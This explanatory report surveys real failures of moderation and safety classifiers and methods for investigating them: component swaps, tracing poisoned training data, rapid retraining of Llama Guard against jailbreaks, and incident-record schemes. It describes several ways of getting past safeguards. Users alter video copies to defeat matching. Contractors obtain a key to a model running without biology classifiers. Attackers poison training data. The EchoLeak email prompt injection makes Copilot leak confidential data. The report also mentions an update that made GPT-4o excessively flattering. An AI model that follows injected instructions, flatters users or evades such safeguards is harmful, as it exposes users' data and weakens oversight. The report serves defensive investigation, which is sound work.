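The outage also weakened a second classifier. Cloudflare's email security product temporarily lost access to a source of information about senders' reputations, which made its spam detection less accurate. Cloudflare reports no critical effect on customers, but the case shows how a fault in a system that supplies a classifier with data can make the classifier worse.

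Cloudflare planned to check files it generates itself as strictly as files from users, add more switches for turning features off everywhere, and review how each part of the routing software handles errors. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, reported another Cloudflare outage on December 5, but this alone does not show that the same weakness caused it.

ThousandEyes (2025) recorded failures from about 11:30 and found that they occurred when Cloudflare's bot-detection feature tried to evaluate requests. Outsiders could therefore confirm when and where the fault occurred, but only Cloudflare could see the database query that led to it.

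### The Christchurch video in 2019

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook. Three parts of Facebook's moderation system failed, each in a different way. The company's explanation of these failures is still useful for that reason, but it describes 2019 technology and is a poor guide to what Meta's classifiers can do now.

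The first was the classifier for live video, which never flagged the broadcast. Rosen (2019) wrote in Facebook's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that such a model needs many thousands of training examples, and that such attacks are rare. He also feared false positives from video games, which can look similar. Rosen mentions millions of live broadcasts a day. If there were 3 million and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 3,000 false alarms a day, or over a million a year, to find perhaps one attack.

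Facebook executives had raised expectations in the two years before the attack by telling the US Congress that the company was investing heavily in AI to block violent videos before anyone saw them. Fortune (2019) recalled these statements that April, when British members of parliament criticised the company.

User reports were the second safeguard. Fewer than 200 people watched the 17-minute broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report arrived 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook sped up its review of reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide, so this one went through a slower procedure. New Zealand's police alerted Facebook, which removed the video within minutes. By then it had about 4,000 views, nearly all from after the broadcast. A faster review might have prevented some of those views, but a user of the message board 8chan had already posted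 a link to a copy hosted elsewhere.

The third part was the software that matches copies of known videos. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 after they had appeared. The software stopped about 80% of the copies that Facebook found. Its true recall was lower if Facebook missed any copies.

Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. Some users edited it to defeat the matching. Others filmed a television or recorded their own screen, which changed the image just as effectively, though they weren't trying to evade detection. Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack, which can stay the same when the picture changes. It also planned to extend faster review to more kinds of report and to share the web addresses of copies, as well as hashes, with other companies.

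Facebook restricted who could broadcast live in May 2019, and that September it announced that police in the United States and Britain would supply footage from firearms training to make up for the shortage of real examples. Newer models that process images and text together can also check a video against a written description of an event without thousands of examples of it, so the shortage is a weaker excuse today. Footage of attacks is still very rare compared with footage of video games, however, so false alarms remain a problem. Copies also remain a problem. When a gunman broadcast an attack in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes, but recordings still spread on other sites.

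### Mail filters that blocked ordinary mail

Microsoft's failures in 2025 were false positives. From April 25, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations, marked messages from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that users found the messages in quarantine and Microsoft fixed the problem in early May. Microsoft said the model had flagged legitimate messages because of "their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks", as quoted in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*.

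That statement identifies the part that failed but explains little else. Any good message that a spam filter blocks resembles spam in some way the filter measures. The resemblance could have started to matter because Microsoft retrained the model or lowered a threshold, or because spammers began using Gmail more. Each of these causes would need a different remedy.

The same service had made a similar mistake between April 22 and April 24, when it flagged legitimate emails containing links to Adobe. TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam* attributes this error, too, to the emails' resemblance to spam. The Gmail problem started about 22 hours after the Adobe one ended. One repair may have contributed to the next error, but the timing is not evidence that it did.

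Tests of the average error rate can easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose one sender accounts for 0.1% of legitimate mail and a new version of the filter blocks half of that sender's messages. The overall false-positive rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. A release gate would therefore need a separate false-positive limit for each large sender.

A longer failure began on February 5, 2026, when Exchange Online started quarantining legitimate messages as phishing. Microsoft blamed the way the service judged links in the messages, and said its criteria were constantly changing because attackers had become better at avoiding detection, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing*. By February 11, Microsoft had released some of the messages, but the recovery was incomplete.

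IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists earlier disruptions to the same service, including one in mid-2024 and one in September 2025. With the Gmail and Adobe cases, that makes at least five in about 20 months. So many similar failures suggest a weakness in how Microsoft tests filter changes, which explaining each incident separately would not reveal. But the list doesn't give a failure rate. Exchange Online handles an enormous amount of mail, and a smaller provider could have a worse filter without anyone writing about it.

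### An apology without a cause

On February 26, 2025, Instagram users complained that their feeds of short videos were full of gore and violence. Meta said the next day that it had "fixed an error" that caused some users to see videos it should not have recommended. *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* (Duffy, 2025) reports that the company apologised, but CBS News' *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content* notes that it gave no details of the problem.

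Some of the videos carried a "sensitive content" label, so Meta's moderation system had already recognised them as disturbing. For those videos at least, the fault probably lay in a later step, such as the rule that keeps labelled videos out of recommendations. If so, retraining a classifier would not have prevented it. This is an outsider's guess, which Meta could easily confirm or correct.

Without knowing the cause of the fault, people outside Meta cannot judge how completely it was repaired. CBS News later identified more than 600 accounts that had posted clips of real violence between February and April 2025, and found that such videos were still easy to reach. Meta may have repaired the fault completely, in which case the remaining videos were ordinary misses, or it may have repaired only the part that drew complaints.

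Meta has explained other errors just as briefly. In June 2025 it said a technical error had caused some Facebook groups to be wrongly suspended. In its integrity report on the false-positive bug late that year, Meta did not say which change caused the bug or which test should have caught it.

### A safety classifier that was switched off

Anthropic disclosed the longest failure in the set, which produced no complaints, in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. Its classifiers against biological weapons had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

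The cause was a software flag meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the recording of flagged exchanges, so the absence of alerts looked the same as an absence of dangerous requests. In its previous risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of these companies could not have screened out even relatively unsophisticated attackers. It adds that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these companies, including as a red teamer.

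To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from other deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a few conversations whose content could have both harmless and harmful uses.

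This is reassuring about careless or open misuse. It is weaker evidence about misuse by someone using a red-teaming job as cover, because staff read few of the transcripts where that would be hardest to spot. If staff drew the 30 from the 378 and found nothing wrong, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be real misuse, at 95% confidence.

The review also depends on Sonnet 5's recall. A model that reads only the human side of a conversation may miss harmless-looking questions that add up to something dangerous. Checking for missed misuse by reading random unflagged exchanges would take a lot of reading. Even if 3,000 of them were harmless, up to 0.1% of the total, or 133,000 exchanges, could still involve misuse. Anthropic could learn more by running the same review on red-teaming transcripts known to contain successful attacks and counting how many it flags.

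Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it concluded that other faults of the same kind were more likely to exist than it had thought, and revised its February assessment. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the estimated risk from chemical and biological weapons rose from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

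In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and closed it off within 90 minutes.

A simple automated test could have shortened the 11-month gap considerably. Once an hour, the test would send a request through every route to the model that the classifier should always block, and alert staff if an answer came back. This would detect a disabled classifier within about an hour. An accuracy test on a stored suite would have found nothing wrong, because the classifier worked properly wherever it was switched on.

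### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Part that failed | Why checks missed it | How people noticed | What the operator did | Who wrote the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, March 2019 | Live broadcast of an attack, then altered copies | Video classifier, report queue, copy matching | Few training examples; over 800 versions | Police alerted Facebook | Added audio matching; reviewed its reporting rules | Facebook |
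| Instagram, February 2025 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Users complained | Unspecified fix | Meta, in a short statement |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | Gmail messages resembled spam | Spam classifier | Not explained in the quoted advisory | Users found mail in quarantine | Fixed the model problem | Microsoft, in an advisory to customers |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Database permissions change | Feature file and the software that reads it | File went everywhere at once, with no safe handling of an oversized one | Automated test | Restored an old file; planned stricter checks | Cloudflare |
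| Microsoft, February 2026 | Changing phishing criteria | Assessment of web links | Not explained in the quoted advisory | Not explained in the quoted advisory | Released some of the trapped mail | Microsoft, in an advisory to customers |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to April 2026 | Internal flag applied to contractors' traffic | Connection between the classifier and the traffic | Flag also stopped the logs | Anthropic found it after February 2026 | Searched past conversations; corrected its risk rating | Anthropic |

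Ordinary engineering faults clearly caused two of the six failures (Cloudflare's and Anthropic's main one) and probably caused Instagram's. In both clear cases, the model itself was working.

Attackers were directly involved in the Christchurch case, where users altered copies to defeat the matching software, and in the misuse of Anthropic's access key. The other cases are harder to sort, because an attacker can contribute to a failure without sending anything that gets past the classifier. Microsoft says it kept changing its phishing criteria because attackers were adapting, and the changes then blocked legitimate mail. Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 bypass also led to more false positives in routine coding.

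A failure's effect on users also influences how quickly anyone notices it. Cloudflare's automated test detected crashes within minutes, and Instagram's users complained almost at once. A missing safety classifier inconveniences nobody, so that failure can go on for months. Wrongful blocks can also stay hidden if the system does not announce them. For example, a user who does not know that a weaker model answered has no reason to report a mistake. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

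### Why the published cases give no rate

This set doesn't show whether engineering faults cause more classifier failures than attacks do, because companies choose which failures to explain. Cloudflare could hardly have hidden an outage that broke websites around the world, and a detailed account helped it reassure customers. A company that discovers a successful bypass has more reason to say little, because the details could help other attackers.

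Suppose that attacks cause 60 of 100 failures in a year and engineering faults cause the other 40. If companies publish accounts of half the faults but only one in 20 of the attacks, readers will see 20 post-mortems about faults and three about attacks. Faults will appear to cause 87% of failures when they cause 40%. Readers can't correct for this because nobody knows the publication rates.

Publication also varies between companies. Anthropic says it described its inactive classifiers partly to encourage other developers to look for the same gap. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Rivals may have had no such gap, not looked for one, or found one and not disclosed it. In all three cases, ranking companies by their number of published failures would put Anthropic last.

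Even an open company chooses what to include in a report. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and code and let it review a different part of the same document, on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions. The review described one incident as among the most informative and criticised Anthropic for removing all details of it. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the details secret.

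Estimating a failure rate would require companies to record every failure above a fixed size, whatever its cause, and to report their traffic and hours of service. An outside body would also have to check some of the records. Silent failures would be missing until someone found them, so the count for any year would keep rising after that year ended.

### Legal duties to investigate

A few laws now require companies to investigate incidents, but they cover classifier failures unevenly. The broadest is the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which applies through national laws to companies such as cloud providers, content delivery networks and social networks. After a significant incident, a company must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally deliver a final report within a month of that notification. The report must include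 the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. A 2024 implementing regulation also requires these companies to review incidents afterwards where appropriate and record what they learn.

These reports go to the authorities and need not be published. The directive defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. An outage like Cloudflare's clearly compromises availability. A classifier's failure to catch hateful posts while the service runs normally fits the definition poorly, for much the same reason that such misses rarely get a CVE identifier.

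Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a more specific duty, requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, investigate them without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. However, the Act does not list ordinary content moderation as a high-risk use, and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under the accompanying voluntary code of practice, they should also analyse the root cause, including any failure of the safeguards. But an incident is serious under the Act only if it led, directly or indirectly, to a harm such as death, serious injury or a breach of fundamental rights. Anthropic's inactive classifiers would probably not count, because the company's review found no clear misuse.

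Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. These are mostly events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and developers need only describe the incident briefly, without explaining its cause. The EU's Digital Services Act does not require a separate investigation of each failure, so Meta did not have to publish the cause of Instagram's error under the Act.

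## Experiments on tracing causes and testing fixes

A release that lowers a classifier's recall often changes several things at once, such as the model, the code that prepares its input and the threshold. Users may also have started posting different content that week. An investigator can separate these causes by experiment if the operator kept the inputs and the old software.

### Swapping one component at a time

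The investigator first saves the inputs on which the system failed, their scores and the exact version of every component, before routine deletion or another release removes them. The investigator then reproduces the failure by running the complete old and new systems on the same labelled inputs. After that, the investigator swaps one component at a time between the two systems, then tests the repair on the original failures and on new cases.

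Suppose a moderation system's recall fell from 92% to 80% after a release. The release changed both the model and the preprocessing, so the investigator runs all four combinations of old and new versions on the same 2,000 violating posts.

| | Old preprocessing | New preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 92% | 81% |
| New model | 91% | 80% |

The new preprocessing lowers the score by 11 points with either model, and the new model lowers it by one point with either preprocessing. Preprocessing therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 12-point drop. Restoring only the old model would have recovered one point.

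Even that one-percentage-point difference, 20 posts out of 2,000, may be due to chance. If the new model missed 70 posts that the old one caught and caught 50 that the old one missed, McNemar's test statistic is 3.3, below the 3.84 needed for significance.

The experiment has to use the same posts throughout because the 92% might have been measured on March's posts and the 80% on April's. If the old system also scores 80% on April's posts, the release did not cause the drop.

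The saved scores help explain what the preprocessing did. If it lowered every score by 0.05, lowering the threshold by 0.05 restores the old recall and false-positive rate. If it lowered only the scores of misspelled slurs, perhaps by deleting unusual characters, a lower threshold would catch those posts again but also produce more false positives elsewhere.

Restoring the old preprocessing brings recall back to 91%, but the team presumably had a reason to change it. If the new code was meant to remove hidden characters that spammers insert, the old code will let that spam through again. Tests of the repair should therefore also include such spam, and the team can add the original misses to the regression suite.

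### When two changes interact

The 12-point drop in recall divides neatly between the two changes only because they act independently. Suppose instead that each change alone lowered recall from 92% to 91%, but both together lowered it to 80%. This could happen if the new preprocessing converts text to lower case and the new model relies heavily on capital letters.

Ten of the 12 points now come from combining the new preprocessing with the new model. An investigator who starts with the old system and adds the new preprocessing first will attribute one point to it and 11 to the model. Adding the model first gives the opposite result. Splitting the loss equally would be fair but would not help anyone repair the system. It is more useful to know that restoring either old component brings recall back to 91%, and that retraining the new model on lower-case text might do the same.

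In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update's changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to the problem when combined.

The number of combinations doubles with each change, so testing every combination of ten changes takes 1,024 runs. Adding each change alone to the old system and removing each alone from the new system takes only 20. In the lower-case example, adding the new preprocessing to the old system lowers performance by one point, but removing it from the new system raises performance by 11. This difference shows that the change interacts with another.

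### Tracing poisoned training data

If the swaps show that the new model is at fault, the cause may be its training data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants examples in that data so that the trained model makes the errors they want. Spammers could try this on a filter that learns from users' "not spam" reports. Swapping models can't identify which of a million training examples are responsible.

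In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe was the first method for tracing a wrong decision back to poisoned data. The method estimates how each training example affected the model's parameters and splits the examples into two groups according to those effects. It then adjusts a copy of the model to forget one group and tests the copy on the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the method discards the forgotten group as harmless. It repeats these steps on the remaining examples until it can discard no more.

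In one poisoning attack on an image classifier, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of about 91%. This rose to about 98% after the model unlearned a group of clean training examples and fell to about 0.1% after it unlearned a poisoned group. These probabilities are calculated from average losses.

The method works with groups of examples because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, an older technique that estimates each example's effect separately. Its precision and recall were below 69% on a small image collection, and on a large one it had not finished after 15 days.

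They tested their own method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong decisions for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that really were poisoned, ranged from 98.4% to 99.8%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method found, ranged from 96.8% to 99.9%. In a collection of 50,000 images, 5,000 of them poisoned, a method with 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall would correctly flag about 4,945 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones.

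The method can also distinguish poisoning from an ordinary bypass, in which the attacker alters only the input. Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,000 such attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and it classified none of them as poisoning. This would help a moderation team decide whether to search its training data.

Attackers who know the method can try to hide their examples. Shan and colleagues report that this lowers precision or recall by less than 4% at most, but one of their results shows precision falling from 99.8% to 94.1%. In that case, hiding the examples also cut the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 21%.

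These results come from image and malware classifiers, so they do not show how well the method would work on hate speech or chatbot requests. The investigator needs the complete training data, the model and the training process. Identifying who supplied the poisoned examples requires reliable records of where each one came from. Even with those records, an attacker could frame an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

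Later work removed the need for the operator to hold the training data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model but send only model updates, not their data, to a central server. The server stores some of these updates, along with copies of the shared model, and uses them after a wrong decision to identify the malicious participants, though not the training examples responsible.

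An earlier version of their paper also reports that the 2022 method performs worse when the training data are unbalanced. This is a serious concern for moderation, because violations are rare and some kinds are much rarer than others.

Poisoned text can also enter a system after training. Some language models look up passages in a database before answering, and a moderation system could use the same design to find relevant rules or past decisions. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a language model to find the planted passages behind a wrong answer. Across three attacks and three datasets, the method wrongly flagged fewer than 2.7% of clean texts and missed fewer than 3.2% of poisoned ones. At a rate of 2.7%, checking 1,000 clean texts would wrongly flag 27, so someone should read the flagged texts before deleting them. Deleting a passage is much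 easier than repairing a poisoned model because it requires no retraining.

### Retraining from a few attacks

Most people who attack moderation systems find a bypass without tampering with the training data. The operator then has to block the bypass without knowing every form it could take. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a developer can do this after seeing only a few successful attacks.

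Researchers tried six kinds of jailbreak on three chatbots, while Meta's Llama Guard 2 screened the requests to each. For each kind, a language model generated up to 1,000 imitations of the observed attack, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then retrained Llama Guard 2 on these imitations and harmless requests.

Retraining the classifier after one observed example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% on average. For modified versions, such as those using a different cipher, the rate fell by 93.6%. Modified attacks therefore kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate. They still belonged to the same six families, so the experiment does not show how the classifier would handle a new kind of attack. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the developer retrains its classifier may be able to exploit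 the process.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. After retraining on the same observed attacks without imitations, the attacks' average success rate across both sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of imitations. Automatically written text patterns also stopped most attacks of the observed kinds but were considerably less effective against modified ones.

Retraining barely increased refusals of harmless requests, partly because the researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep its original refusal rate. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. They had also used harmless WildChat requests in the retraining, which they acknowledge may have improved the result. The collection had been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it probably contained few of the borderline requests that classifiers most often block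 by mistake. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop the Fable 5 bypass, the classifier flagged more harmless coding requests.

A fast repair is most useful when each failure does little harm. Suppose a spammer sends 100,000 messages a day for ten days, and all of them get through until the operator retrains the filter at the end of the first day. Without retraining, another 900,000 would get through over the next nine days. If the retrained filter stops 99.6% of them, 3,600 get through. If the spammer modifies the messages and the filter stops only 93.6%, 57,600 get through. But if one answer from a chatbot could help someone cause mass casualties, a repair on the second day may come too late, and Peng and colleagues advise against relying on rapid response alone in such cases.

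The method also depends on noticing the attack. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbreak, but only after the answer had gone out. An operator that deletes conversations immediately would have to rely on outside reports for examples.

### The records an investigator needs

Outsiders can rarely carry out these experiments because they lack the records. Ezell and colleagues reviewed the public information about EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in 2025 that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal confidential data when it processed a malicious email. They could see that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the hidden instructions in the email nor the release of the data, but they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had followed them despite recognising that they weren't. The first error calls for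 clearer labelling of where text comes from, and the second for training the model to ignore such instructions.

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) presents a standard set of fields for reporting AI security incidents, based on interviews with twelve specialists in mid-2024. The scheme records vulnerabilities separately from the incidents they cause, because one weakness can lead to several incidents and one incident can involve several weaknesses. In late 2025 the European standards body ETSI chose the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard.

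Its main gap for moderation is that it does not yet cover systems with several AI models or components. Ezell and colleagues fill much of this gap by asking for the inputs and outputs of every component, including classifiers. The table combines the two lists and adds a final row of records specific to moderation.

| Record | What the investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of each component, with times | Find the first component that behaved differently |
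| Exact versions and settings | Run the failed system again |
| Log of changes to data, training and surrounding code | Decide which components to swap |
| Origin of the training data, model weights and code | Trace a bad source and warn others who use it |
| Who had access to the data, the model and its queries | Work out how an attacker got in |
| Safeguards in place and how the attack got past them | Decide which safeguard to repair |
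| Scores, thresholds, policy version and reviewers' decisions | Distinguish classifier errors from errors in the rules or in human review |

Some safety classifiers are language models that write out their reasoning. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping this reasoning because it can contain a false assumption that explains the error. The written reasoning does not always match what produced the decision, so investigators should use it to form hypotheses and then test them with component swaps.

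Different people can fill in the standard fields fairly consistently. Three of the researchers described the same five incidents, and on average 71% of the tags any of them used were shared. They disagreed most about harm. Five incidents are too few to show how consistent ordinary staff would be. Early users also called the form bureaucratic because it asked for information they did not have or did not want to disclose.

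### Privacy and retention

The most useful records are also the most sensitive, because conversations can reveal health problems, business secrets or details about people who never used the service. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default.

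Such a policy limits how far back an investigator can look. If a faulty release goes unnoticed for 90 days, a 30-day limit leaves no inputs from before the release or from the first two months after it. A fault that left Anthropic's biology classifiers inactive on contractor platforms went unrepaired for eleven months.

If only detected violations are kept for longer, the long-term store contains what the classifier flagged, correctly or not, and the violations it missed are deleted with the ordinary traffic. Investigators need those missed cases to find out why recall fell.

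An operator could also keep a random sample of unflagged content, but violations are rare, so this would mean storing many harmless posts, at the expense of users' privacy, to find a few missed violations. If 0.1% of posts break the rules and recall is 80%, a sample of 100,000 unflagged posts would contain about 20 missed violations. Sampling by score band, as auditors can, would find more of them per post stored.

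Scores and version numbers are much less sensitive than user content, so an operator can keep them for longer. These records can show that scores fell on the day of a release, but rerunning the old preprocessing requires the original content. An operator can also write a set of test posts and rerun them indefinitely without exposing any user, although they will miss problems that their writers did not think of.

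Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a limited default period, and for longer if an investigation begins or the system is used in a high-risk setting. Public incident reports would contain redacted extracts, and investigators could request the full records. This is a sensible compromise for failures that someone notices quickly. For failures that take longer to notice, the operator could keep conversations in which users report an error, if those users agree. OpenAI's feedback process already lets users include a conversation's identifier, which the company can use to find the logs.

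The same conflict affects training data. The 2022 tracing method needs all of the training data, possibly years after the operator collected it, while users may expect the operator to erase the posts they delete. If the operator erases a post but keeps a record of its source and of the model versions trained on it, the operator could still identify a suspicious supplier but could no longer test whether that post caused the error.
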